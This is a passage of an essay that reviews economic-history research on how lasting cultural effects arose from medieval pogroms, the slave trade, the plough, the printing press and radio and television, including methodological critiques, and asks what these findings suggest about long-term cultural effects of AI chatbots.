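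Antisemitism is a more likely explanation for the differences between these towns than a general taste for extreme politics. In 1922 a German nationalist party expelled some of its most outspoken antisemites, who formed a party with a similar programme but more radical hostility to Jews. In the 1924 election, the original party did worse in towns with a medieval pogrom, and the breakaway party did better there by a roughly similar share of the vote. The Communists did not do significantly better in those towns.

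Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked, in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, whether the slave trade had left Africans less willing to trust one another. Slavers bought captives as well as seizing them in raids. In the 1840s a missionary interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone, and almost a fifth said that relatives or friends had sold them. In such conditions, suspicion could protect people, and parents might have taught it to their children.

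Nunn and Wantchekon matched records of slaves' ethnic origins to a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups in 17 countries. People trusted their relatives, neighbours and local councils less if their ethnic group had lost more members to slavery relative to its land area. A one standard deviation increase in these losses was associated with a fall in trust of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations. The losses account for only about 1 per cent of the differences between individuals in how much they trust their neighbours.

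Groups that were less trusting to begin with might have sold more slaves. To account for this, the two economists used distance from the coast as an instrumental variable, a factor assumed to affect trust only through its effect on exposure to the slave trade. The estimated effect remained. They found no significant link between distance from the coast and trust in samples from Asia and from outside Africa more widely, which supports the assumption.

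To separate inherited attitudes from local conditions, they then looked at people who had moved away from their ancestral area. The history of the place where people now live should matter most if weak courts and corrupt councils caused the mistrust, while the history of their own ethnic group should matter most if families passed it on. Both mattered, but the group's history had at least twice the effect. The study doesn't establish whether that effect came from upbringing or from slavers having taken more of the naturally trusting people, which the paper treats as a theoretical possibility.

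Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, traced present-day differences in gender roles to whether people's ancestors farmed with ploughs. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, which may have led societies with ploughs to leave farming to men and the home to women. Their descendants now have less equal views of gender roles, and fewer women in paid work, politics and business. Societies with unequal norms might have been more likely to adopt the plough in the first place. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used an instrumental variable based on whether the local soil and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing, and found the same pattern.

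Alesina and colleagues also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. They found that, among people born and raised in the same country, those whose ancestors had used the plough held less equal views about gender. Most of these people have probably never ploughed a field, so a technology can influence norms long after the work that gave rise to them has gone. However, the comparison covers only one generation after migration, so it can't show how long the difference lasts in later generations.

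### Where persistence failed

In German cities that belonged to the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading alliance, a pogrom in 1349 did not predict antisemitism in the twentieth century. The link was also weaker in southern German cities that were more open to trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. The fast-growing cities grew through migration, and the migrants brought attitudes from elsewhere. Remote towns kept their old attitudes no more reliably than less remote ones, so isolation alone doesn't explain persistence.

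National politics could also outweigh a local difference that had lasted for almost 600 years. The Nazi Party won about five times as many votes in 1930 as in 1928, but the gap in its support between towns with and without a medieval pogrom hardly changed. By 1933 the gap had disappeared. Voigtländer and Voth think this was because the party had toned down its antisemitism to attract protest voters.

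The slave trade's effect on trust in Africa may be fading too. Nunn and Wantchekon compare it with the division of Germany, which lasted 45 years and left East Germans more favourable to government intervention than West Germans. Other researchers estimated that this difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear after reunification. The slave trade lasted over 400 years, so if its effects faded in proportion, they would take roughly 180 to 360 years to disappear. The survey took place only about 100 years after the trade ended, which is too soon to tell whether the change is permanent or slowly reversing.

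Persistence studies also measure differences between groups, which can last even as every group changes. Voigtländer and Voth note that attitudes to working women have changed radically since the 1960s, even though people with plough-using ancestors still hold less egalitarian views on average. If support for women working rises from 20 to 70 per cent in one country and from 30 to 80 per cent in another, the ten-point gap persists even though support has risen by 50 points in both.

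Such studies could reveal less about AI because they depend on comparisons with places that escaped the event. Aachen, for example, had no recorded pogrom in 1349, even though the citizens of Brussels had written to warn the city about well poisoning. If people everywhere begin to use similar chatbots within a few years, there may be no comparable place without them. A worldwide change could then be harder to measure than any of these historical effects, even if it were larger.

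The German exceptions also make it doubtful that AI would affect culture as the events in these studies did. Old attitudes survived best where few outsiders arrived. A widely used chatbot that spreads ideas from around the world might weaken local traditions as migrants did, but people may respond differently to a chatbot than to a neighbour.

### Why neighbouring places can mislead

The economist Morgan Kelly raised a statistical objection to this whole field in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Nearby places tend to be alike in many ways, including climate, religion and income. If an old event and a modern attitude are each concentrated in certain areas, those areas can overlap by chance, and researchers using a standard analysis may mistake the overlap for a strong link.

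Imagine 300 towns in ten regions of 30. Within each region, the towns' histories have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and so do their modern attitudes, but history has no effect on attitudes. An analysis that treats the towns as 300 independent cases underestimates the variance of its result by a factor of

1 + 29 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 8.25.

The true margin of error is then almost three times as wide as the reported one. Such a study would find a "statistically significant" link nearly half the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

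Kelly tested published studies by replacing the historical variable with artificial noise in which nearby places had similar values. The noise often fitted the modern data at least as well as the real historical variable did. Strong statistical significance is therefore not enough to establish a finding of this kind, though the test doesn't prove that any particular finding is false.

Two of the studies already contained partial answers. Nunn and Wantchekon recalculated their margins of error with a method that allows people who live less than five degrees (about 550 kilometres) apart to resemble one another, and the margins barely changed. Their answer is partial because the method doesn't allow for resemblance over longer distances.

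Voigtländer and Voth compared each town that had a medieval pogrom with the two nearest towns that didn't, typically about 20 miles away. In Göppingen, for example, people attacked the Jews, while those in nearby Kirchheim were unharmed. In this comparison, the difference in twentieth-century antisemitism remained about as large as before. A broad regional pattern would affect neighboring towns alike, so it can't easily explain the result. This makes the German finding the least vulnerable of the three to Kelly's objection.

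Instrumental variables can also cluster geographically, so using one does not solve the problem by itself. Soil, climate and distance from the coast, for example, all vary gradually across a map. Evidence from immigrants' children helps rule out effects of where people live now. But the children's ancestors came from countries that also cluster, so some other feature of those regions could still explain the difference.

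Studies of lasting historical influence also have a selection problem that better statistics can't solve. Researchers usually start from an old event that they suspect still matters, and events whose effects disappeared rarely become the subject of a paper. The published studies therefore show that some influences last for centuries, but not what share of them do.

### Persistence when conditions change quickly

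Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who co-wrote the plough study, looked for a general reason why some groups keep their customs longer than others. They started from the idea that following tradition is useful only while the conditions that shaped it last. If a custom has a 1 per cent chance of going out of date each year, it has a 78 per cent chance of still being useful after 25 years. If the annual chance is 5 per cent, this falls to 28 per cent, and children have much less reason to do as their parents did.

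*Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021) measured how much the climate varied from one generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900 in the places where people's ancestors lived. Groups whose ancestors experienced more variation now consider tradition less important and have kept fewer of their old customs.

If the same applies to rapid technological change, AI could make culture as a whole less persistent. People would have less reason to copy their parents, which would make a large cultural shift more likely. But their own children would also have less reason to copy them, so the shift would be less likely to last. A habit that spread because of chatbots in the 2020s might then fade sooner than a medieval prejudice did.

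The evidence for this is indirect. Giuliano and Nunn studied variation in climate over 14 centuries, which gave groups many generations to develop a weaker attachment to tradition. A few decades of disruption might not have that effect, or might even lead people to hold on to familiar customs more tightly. If change later slowed again, the customs people had by then would have time to become traditions, much as the early draws in the urn have the greatest influence on its final contents.

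### From centuries to 100,000 years

Six centuries is a very long time for an attitude to survive, but it is only 0.6 per cent of the 100,000 years that a change must last to meet Ord's cut-off if humanity's future is a million years. This percentage understates the shortfall, because small losses add up. The table shows how much of a cultural difference would remain if it shrank by a fixed percentage every 30-year generation.

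| Loss per generation | Left after 600 years | Left after 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | practically nothing |
| 1% | 82% | practically nothing |
| 0.02% | 99.6% | about 51% |

A cultural difference could shrink by no more than about 0.02 per cent per generation for half of it to remain after 100,000 years. No study of the past 600 years could distinguish that rate from zero, or even from a rate several times as high. Medieval attitudes are also hard to measure precisely enough to estimate how much of the original difference has gone.

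Historical persistence therefore gives only limited support to the idea that AI could keep values fixed for a very long time. Families and towns can pass on an attitude for centuries without any central authority, which makes it more plausible that ordinary AI use could have effects lasting that long. But the same studies found that trade, migration and mass politics could interrupt this transmission. The institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have to prevent every such interruption for more than 3,000 generations, while the longest of these studies covers about 20.

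## What the printing press changed in Europe

Printing affected cultural transmission directly by changing how people copied and passed on texts, whereas the plough changed culture indirectly through its effect on who did which work.

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Setting the type took a lot of work, but a printer did it only once for a whole print run. *New Media and Market Structure*, a preliminary draft by the economists Dittmar and Seabold (2017), gives figures for a 1483 edition of Plato's dialogues. The printer spent three florins on setting every 20 pages and then printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe could charge one florin to copy 20 pages once. Leaving aside paper and other costs, printing was therefore cheaper for four or more copies. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports that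 the price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500.

### Eisenstein and Johns on reliable texts

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing made books cheaper and also standardised and preserved texts, which let each generation build on the work of the last.

If a scribe miscopies one number in 500, a table of 5,000 star positions picks up about ten errors each time it is copied, and about 30 after three successive copies. Printed copies of the same edition mostly share the same errors. An astronomer in Kraków who finds one can write to the printer, who can correct it for everyone in the next edition, so the best available table improves over time instead of getting worse. Eisenstein called this property "typographical fixity", and in a passage quoted on the website A Working Library she calls it "a basic prerequisite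 for the rapid advancement of learning". In Henrich's model of skills, fewer copying errors mean faster growth in every generation, so the change Eisenstein describes would be a change of trajectory.

The historian Adrian Johns disagreed with Eisenstein about where this reliability came from. In his view, people and institutions had to make print reliable, which took a long time, because the press itself did not make a text trustworthy. The two historians debated the question in the *American Historical Review*, where Eisenstein (2002) defended her thesis in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* and Johns (2002) replied in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*.

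Some evidence from early printing supports Johns's view. There was no copyright, and a popular work usually spread because printers in other cities set it again from scratch. Each printer could add new mistakes. Even the letters varied. Dittmar cites a computer analysis that found hundreds of versions of each letter in a papal bull Gutenberg printed in 1456. Johns also argued that scribal culture lasted for well over a century after the press spread.

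The disagreement over how accurate printed books were matters more for some texts than for others. A misprint can ruin a star table, but a pamphlet attacking the pope works just as well with a few spelling mistakes. The economic studies of printing don't settle the disagreement, because they measure what happened in cities that had a press, not how accurate their books were.

### Distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable

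Printers chose to work mostly in large cities. Of the cities with known populations, 30 per cent had a press by 1500, and these held 58 per cent of the people. If these cities later did well, the reason might be whatever had attracted the printers, rather than the presses themselves.

Dittmar used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable for early adoption of the press. Casting good type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which early printers kept secret. Almost all of these printers were Germans, and most had trained under Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. They carried the technique outwards from Mainz, and the first known printed instructions for making type appeared only in 1540. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, whether or not they had good prospects.

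Two of Dittmar's results show how the method works. When the logarithm of a city's distance rises by 1, which means it is about 2.7 times as far away, its chance of having a press by 1500 falls by 0.06. Its growth between 1500 and 1600 falls by 0.03, measured as the change in the logarithm of its population. If distance affected growth only through printing, then 0.06 of a press is worth 0.03 of growth, and a whole press is worth

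0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5.

Without rounding, the answer is 0.58, or about 78 percentage points of extra growth over the century.

If distance affected growth other than through printing, even a small effect would bias the estimate, because dividing by 0.06 multiplies any error by about 17. For example, if being farther away lowered growth by 0.01 because of worse trade routes, the estimate would be too high by about 0.17.

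In Dittmar's checks, distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg had no significant effect when he used it in place of distance from Mainz. Cities near Mainz were no more likely to have had a university in 1450. He also found no significant link between distance from Mainz and growth from 1400 to 1500, before printing could have had much effect. But the estimate for that century was larger than the one for the later century (−0.05 compared with −0.03) and much less precise, so cities near Mainz could already have been growing faster. Distance also varies smoothly across the map, so Kelly's objection about neighbouring places applies too.

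### Faster growth in cities with presses

Dittmar's main finding is that cities where printers set up presses in the 1400s grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. For example, a city of 10,000 that would have gained 3,000 people without a press would have gained about 4,800 with one.

The table converts his results without the instrumental variable into differences in city size. These results compare cities with and without early presses, after allowing for initial population, ports, rivers, universities and other factors.

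| Period | Extra size gained by cities with presses |
|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 7% (could be chance) |
| 1500–1600 | 21% |
| 1500–1700 | 30% |
| 1500–1800 | 35% |

Dittmar thinks business knowledge explains much of the effect. The first known printed mathematics book in Europe, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, taught young men how to calculate for trade, and printers produced hundreds of merchants' manuals over the following decades. These benefits stayed local because books were heavy, fragile and expensive to move. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

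The results for ports fit this explanation. In a smaller set of cities with complete population records, ports with presses gained a fourfold advantage in size over ports without them between 1500 and 1600. Away from the coast, the advantage was about 10 per cent and could have been due to chance. Ports were less likely than other cities to get a press, so printers don't seem to have simply followed growing trade. But only 16 ports in this set had early presses, and the average effect for Europe depends heavily on them.

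It is also unclear how much of this growth was new rather than moved from other places. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so they grew only by attracting migrants, and a city with a press could have drawn people away from its neighbours. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that presses did not slow growth elsewhere. Economists studying whole countries have found no evidence that printing raised productivity.

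### Printing and the Reformation

Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Catholic Church in 1517, and printers in several cities reprinted them within months. By 1520 he had written 30 publications that sold over 300,000 copies. Most people couldn't read, but pamphlets were only about eight pages long, and someone could read them aloud at an inn. Preachers also read them and repeated their arguments in church.

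Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether printing helped the Reformation succeed by comparing cities with and without an early press. He also used distance from Mainz as an instrument for having an early press. He concluded that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

Two earlier drafts by Rubin give quite different figures. The January 2011 draft covered the Holy Roman Empire, which included most of German-speaking Europe. The May 2012 draft covered Central and Western Europe, though its main estimates could use only regions where some cities converted and others did not.

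| Draft and cities compared | Uses distance from Mainz | Protestant by 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, Holy Roman Empire | No | | +8.8 points | |
| 2011, Holy Roman Empire | Yes | | +19.5 points | |
| 2012, regions where religion varied | No | no clear difference | +9.4 points | +11.0 points |
| 2012, regions where religion varied | Yes | +52.1 points | +43.6 points | +28.7 points |

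The estimates for 1560 that use the instrument differ by a factor of more than two. The drafts covered different cities and used different statistical methods, so the gap shows how much the estimated effect depends on such choices. It doesn't mean that Rubin found an error in the first draft. When he applied the 2011 draft's method to the 2012 data, the estimate for 1600 became negative, although it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

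Using distance from Mainz as an instrument also raises the estimates a great deal. Rubin argues that bishops' cities attracted printers, because the Church bought so much printing, but were slow to turn Protestant, so a simple comparison would hide much of the effect of the press. This is plausible, but the estimates would also be inflated if distance from Mainz affected religion in some way other than through printing. Rubin controls for distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, and from Zürich, where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. But Mainz itself was religiously unusual, since its archbishop helped elect the emperor.

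Rubin also found no link in his sample between a city's distance from Mainz and its growth in the sixteenth century, but Dittmar's main estimate depends on such a link. Both findings could be right, because Rubin's sample leaves out countries such as Italy and Spain, where religion did not vary. In that case, the effect of printing on city growth may depend on which cities are in the sample.

### Competition between printers

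Dittmar and Rubin both treat a press as something a city either had or lacked. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) instead ask what printers chose to print and whether competition changed their choices.

Nearly 40 per cent of cities with printing had only one firm, and where there were several, they often agreed not to compete. A city's only printer had good reason not to publish Luther, because city councils were important customers and mostly opposed reform at first. Printing Protestant works could mean losing official contracts. A rival without such contracts had less to lose. Many printers had no strong loyalty to either side. In Erfurt, for example, Johan Knappe published both Luther's writings and the papal bull condemning them.

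Competition might also result from local demand, because a city with many eager readers would attract more printers. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used printers' deaths as shocks to competition. A master printer's death often broke up local agreements and gave newcomers a chance to enter. *New media, competition and growth* (Dittmar 2015), an earlier study of over 7,000 printing firms, found that a firm's output fell sharply when its owner died, but the city's total output rose and stayed higher.

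According to the 2017 draft, the two economists measured content using records of almost 300,000 editions printed before 1600. They identified merchants' manuals by hand. For religious works, they trained a statistical model on the titles of 459 authors whose religion they knew, and it classified 86 per cent of those authors correctly. They measured competition just before 1517, so that the Reformation could not have caused it.

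Cities with more competition among printers before 1517 later printed more religious works, especially Protestant ones. Cities that printed more Protestant works were more likely to pass Reformation laws, which changed church services and set up public schools. Deaths of printers who specialised in merchants' manuals changed how many manuals a city produced and how much it grew, while deaths of other printers had no effect on growth.

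This method would be misleading if an epidemic killed printers along with many of their customers. Comparisons with the deaths of retired printers and printers in other specialities help rule this out, because an epidemic would kill those printers too.

If the finding is right, the effect of a press on a city depended partly on how many printing firms the city had and who their main customers were.

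### How long the effects took and how long they lasted

The Reformation began 67 years after Gutenberg's invention, and some changes took longer. Europeans had known about Arabic numerals since the 1200s, but merchants went on using Roman ones. Printed manuals then taught people to calculate with Arabic numerals, which first appear in the records of Antwerp's schoolmasters in 1545 and had replaced Roman numerals there by 1580. Frans de Pape, an Antwerp cloth merchant, switched in the 1560s. Someone who studied only the first 50 years of printing would have missed most of its effect on arithmetic.

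Arabic numerals are still in use, so this change has lasted over 400 years. But they make arithmetic much easier, so merchants would probably have adopted them eventually even without printed manuals. In Ord's terms, printing may only have made the change happen sooner.

The evidence on city growth fits a lasting increase in city size better than a change in long-run trajectory. Cities with early presses kept the advantage they gained in the sixteenth century. Among cities with complete records, those with early presses also grew somewhat faster over the next two centuries, but the differences could be due to chance. Ports with presses were an exception and kept growing significantly faster until 1800.

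In Rubin's 2012 draft, the effect of having an early press on a city's religion shrank from 52 points in 1530 to 29 in 1600. He suggests that an early press came to matter less because of politics, the Catholic Counter-Reformation and the spread of presses to more cities. But in 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most rulers in the Holy Roman Empire choose the religion of their territory. Dittmar and Seabold think this settlement preserved the distribution of Protestants and Catholics for several centuries, although some Austrian cities later returned to Catholicism. Printing helped to change people's beliefs while the outcome was still open, and a treaty between rulers was then a large part of why the result lasted.

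Few people in 1480 could have foreseen these changes. The Church was one of printing's biggest early customers, and used it for papal decrees, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which offered relief from punishment for sins. It had good reason to expect the press to strengthen it. Luther then used the press to attack the sale of indulgences.

The economic effects were also hard to predict. German cities with early presses grew more slowly between 1500 and 1800 than those without, largely because of the Thirty Years War, which began in 1618. German printers' output fell by roughly 80 per cent during the war. Dittmar points out that printing had helped to spread the religious divisions behind such wars. So although printing could make a city richer by helping merchants learn arithmetic, it could also make the city poorer by fuelling a religious war.

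### France, the Ottoman Empire and East Asia

Most of the evidence about printing and religion comes from German-speaking cities. Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, surveyed publishing across Europe and found that regional printing industries differed radically, which affected how easily controversial books could be published. France differed from the German pattern in almost every respect. They therefore doubt that print and Protestantism had any natural affinity. Rubin's result is compatible with this because his estimates come mostly from the Holy Roman Empire, where political power was divided among many princes and self-governing cities.

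The Ottoman Empire did not permit printing in Ottoman Turkish until the eighteenth century, almost 300 years after Gutenberg. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin attribute the delay to the sultans' reliance on religious authorities, who gave their rule legitimacy and whose influence printing would have weakened. European rulers relied less on the Church for legitimacy, and the Church could not have stopped printing by itself. On their account, whether printing could spread depended on political conditions that already existed.

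Chinese printers used movable type in the eleventh century, and Korean printers were casting metal type before Gutenberg was born. Neither country went through anything like the Reformation as a result. This is strong evidence against the idea that movable type leads to one particular kind of social change, but much weaker evidence about why Europe was different. Chinese writing uses thousands of characters, so a printer needed far more type, and carving a whole page into a wooden block was often more practical. Governments, religions and book markets also differed.

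Dittmar and Rubin could estimate how a press affected a European city because hundreds of cities differed in whether they had one. But in nearly all of them, people wrote with an alphabet, printers worked for profit, and rulers at first left printers alone. Historians therefore can't tell by comparing these cities how much of the effect depended on those shared conditions. They would have to compare large regions, but there are only a few, and these differ in too many ways at once.

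## What radio and television changed

Printing spread from city to city over decades, but a television transmitter reaches every set within range on its first day of operation. Economists can therefore date people's exposure to broadcasting much more exactly than their exposure to print. They have linked broadcasting to changes in family size, voting, club membership and attitudes to women. Most of the measured effects are modest, and few studies show whether they lasted.

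### How transmitters create natural experiments

One method compares places that a network reached at different times. Suppose a channel reaches one town in 1975 and another in 1985. Between 1970 and 1980, births per woman fall by 0.4 in the first town and by 0.3 in the second. The extra fall of 0.1 is the estimated effect of the channel. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between the towns and of nationwide changes, but it fails if the network chose to start where births were about to fall faster anyway.

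Another method uses hills. In open country a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts its power to a quarter. A ridge can block it altogether. Engineers have software that predicts the signal at any point from the position, height and power of every transmitter and the shape of the land. Researchers can then estimate

Y = βS + γF + controls,

where Y is an outcome such as a party's vote share, S is the predicted signal, and F is the signal the town would get if the land were flat. Two towns with the same F are equally well placed for the transmitters, so β compares a town in clear view of them with one behind a ridge. The controls include altitude and steepness, because mountain villages differ from valley villages in more than their reception.

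Like the persistence studies, both methods measure only differences between places, so they miss any effect television has on the whole country, for example by changing what national politicians say.

### Brazilian soap operas and family size

Most Brazilians, rich and poor, used to watch the same evening soap operas, or novelas, nearly all made by one network, Rede Globo. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 novelas that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one. At 1970 birth rates, the average Brazilian woman would have had almost six.

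Globo's signal covered 4 of about 3,700 areas in 1970 and 3,147 in 1991. It reached the most developed areas first, where families were already smaller. In a comparison that adjusts only for the national decline in fertility, women in areas with Globo had about 0.3 fewer children than women elsewhere. When the three economists also adjusted for permanent differences between areas and for changes in wealth, education and age, the gap fell to about 0.03, which means that nine-tenths of it had come from Globo's choice of areas.

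The remaining effect is small, but the evidence for it is fairly convincing. The published version of the study, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), found that Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. This is similar to the effect of an extra 1.6 years of schooling, and over 20 years it would amount to one fewer birth for every ten women.

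Births began to fall faster only after Globo arrived, which makes it less likely that the network had simply followed a trend. Several results also suggest that the stories mattered, and not just having something to do in the evening:

- In areas with Globo, there was a 33 per cent chance that the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. In areas without it, the chance was 8.5 per cent.
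- The effect was larger for women close in age to that year's heroines.
- SBT, a rival network that showed imported Mexican and American programmes, had no significant effect on births.

The SBT result is the weakest of these, since an estimate that could be zero could also be fairly close to Globo's.

La Ferrara and colleagues found no significant effect on women under 25. Older women had fewer births, so couples seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later. The effect appeared soon after Globo's arrival and stayed about the same size over the next ten years, which looks like a single lasting drop in the birth rate. Globo accounts for only about 7 per cent of the fall in Brazilian fertility, and birth rates were falling in many other countries too. Television may therefore have brought smaller families to some areas a little sooner than they would have come anyway.

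The military government that promoted Globo wanted to unify the country and settle its remote borderlands. It had no policy of reducing births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. But several of Globo's writers were in political trouble with the regime and used their plots to promote new ideas, including women's independence. The government did not foresee the effects of the medium it had backed, just as the Church had not when it backed the printing press.

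### Cable television in Indian villages

In 2009 the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster reported much faster changes in rural India. They used a survey of 180 villages, repeated each year from 2001 to 2003, and compared the 21 villages that got cable television in that period with the rest. In the year cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and less likely to be pregnant. They also had more say in household decisions, and more young girls went to school.

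Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, repeated the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced most of the results. Their further checks make the findings look less general. Cable had no effect on women with no schooling, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. The measure of attitudes to beating combined six questions, and the answers to three of them did not change when cable arrived.

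Jensen and Oster also misdescribed the question whose answers changed most. They reported that it asked whether a man could beat his wife if her family failed to provide expected jewellery or money, but interviewers had asked about a wife who took household money and misused it. About 80 per cent of women in Tamil Nadu said yes to the question about misused money, compared with 3 per cent of women who said yes to the dowry question in a national survey. Without the question about misused money, the effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones instead counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, they found no effect.

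The small number of villages is a problem too. A single unusual village makes up almost 5 per cent of those that gained cable. In a sample this small, an estimate of a small effect usually reaches statistical significance only if it is too large, so the published figures probably overstate any real change. The study is reasonable evidence that television quickly affected some women's answers, but it can't show that the change lasted, because the survey ended within two years of cable's arrival.

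### Television, radio and village groups in Indonesia

The political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television for much of the decline of clubs and associations in the United States. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) tested the idea in more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains give neighbouring villages different reception. The average village had 179 groups, including religious study circles, savings clubs and neighbourhood associations, and adults went to nearly one meeting a week on average.

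People spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio for each extra channel their village could receive. Places with good television reception usually have good radio reception too, so the study can't separate their effects. Villages also had about 7 per cent fewer groups for each extra channel, or 12 to 13 fewer in an average village, and people said they trusted others less.

Villages with different reception might also have differed in other ways, so Olken also looked at how rural Indonesia as a whole changed after private television began in 1993. Each channel an area gained lowered a person's chance of taking part in any social organisation over three months by 2.4 percentage points. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone.

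Putnam had also argued that communities with weaker social ties govern themselves worse. The Javanese villages in Olken's study were all about to build a road with public money, and in those with good television reception, fewer people came to the planning and monitoring meetings. But just as many people spoke at the meetings, attendees were just as likely to discuss corruption, and engineers' estimates of each road's actual cost showed no more theft. Olken warns against reading too much into this, because television could affect village government in other ways. Still, social activity fell measurably without visible damage to village government, so a study that found chatbot users talking less to their colleagues would also need a separate test of whether their work got worse.

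### German radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

German radio is the clearest case of the same medium having opposite effects. Until 1929 it broadcast mostly music, literature and lectures. The democratic Weimar government then added political news that favoured its own side, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, took control of the stations, and filled them with propaganda for the election five weeks later.

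Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with stronger and weaker signals in each election and estimated what would have happened without radio:

| Election | Who controlled political news | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

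The 2.9-point difference in 1933 is about a quarter of the Nazi Party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933. The Nazis were also arresting opponents and attacking their meetings, so radio was only one of several causes. Both estimates assume that the effect on people near a transmitter applies to the whole country.

Pro-government radio news had reduced support for the Nazis over several elections, but five weeks of pro-Nazi broadcasts reversed that effect. Recent broadcasts influenced listeners more than earlier ones, which had not given them a lasting resistance to extremism. This is a reason to doubt that a chatbot's advice will keep influencing people after its developer changes the model.

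The effect also depended on what listeners already believed. After 1933, antisemitic broadcasts led to more deportations of Jews, many of which followed denunciations by neighbours, and to more hostile letters to *Der Stürmer*. This happened mainly in places with a history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether the town had a pogrom in 1348–50. In historically tolerant places, broadcasts reduced both. If propaganda had only told people that they could safely attack Jews, it should not have reduced either anywhere, so it must have persuaded some listeners and repelled others.

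Radio widened the gap between towns that already differed, rather than replacing local traditions with one national opinion. This helps to explain how a medieval prejudice and a modern medium could both matter.

### Effects that lasted after everyone had access

A better test of persistence is whether places still differ after the late adopters have caught up. Italy provides such a test. Silvio Berlusconi built a private television network, Mediaset, in the early 1980s by buying up local stations. It reached about half the population in 1985 and 98 per cent by 1990. It showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, but no news until 1991. Berlusconi entered politics only at the end of 1993.

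In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) used the technical records of all 1,710 transmitters in use in 1985 to calculate the signal in Italy's 8,100 municipalities. Places that received Mediaset's light entertainment before 1985, a few years earlier than others, gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994. The effect lasted through five elections, up to 2008, almost 25 years after the early exposure. The 2019 published article also reports this finding.

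The effect was close to 10 points among people who had been under 10, or at least 55, when Mediaset reached them. These age groups watched the most television, but the reasons seem to differ. The older viewers became attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi, so the effect on them reflects continued exposure to Mediaset rather than a lasting effect of the early programmes. The youngest viewers did worse in literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics and voluntary work. Berlusconi used simpler language than other politicians and did well among less educated voters. Someone aged 55 in 1985 would have been 78 in 2008, so by then much of the remaining effect probably came from those who had watched as children.

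In 2013 the advantage to Berlusconi's party disappeared. The same places gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. Durante and colleagues conclude that early exposure to Mediaset had made people more receptive to populists in general. That is plausible, since both leaders were media personalities who attacked professional politicians. But the interpretation came after the result, and if Five Star had done no better in those places, the loss of Berlusconi's advantage would have looked like the effect fading.

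Researchers also disagree about what lasted. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) suggests that the programmes promoted particular values instead of making viewers less able to think. In a 2006 survey, early access to Mediaset had larger and more reliable effects on people's values than on their political attitudes. If this interpretation is right, election results understate the cultural change.

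Earlier American research is another reason for caution about blaming television in general for the lower test scores. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used the spread of television in the United States to study its effect on children's education. Durante and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that viewing at a young age can affect cognitive skills, with educational and entertainment programmes having opposite effects. The average effect of all programmes could then be close to zero even if each kind had a real effect. A study comparing students with and without chatbots could likewise find an average effect near zero if it ignored whether students used the chatbots for explanations or for finished essays.

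East Germany offers another test, because only parts of it could receive West German television before the Berlin Wall fell. After reunification, people in all parts could watch the same channels and buy the same goods, so remaining differences could be due to what they had watched earlier. Durante and colleagues cite a study of this case by the economists Leonardo Bursztyn and Davide Cantoni as evidence that television can have lasting effects on what people buy. But shopping habits may be easier to change than values, because people can try another brand without giving up a belief.

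Even the Italian study covers less than 30 years, or about one generation. It shows that childhood viewing could affect people in adulthood, but not whether they passed the effect on to their own children.

### AI compared with printing and broadcasting

The table compares AI with radio and television. The entries for AI describe chatbots because they are the most widely used systems that produce new text.

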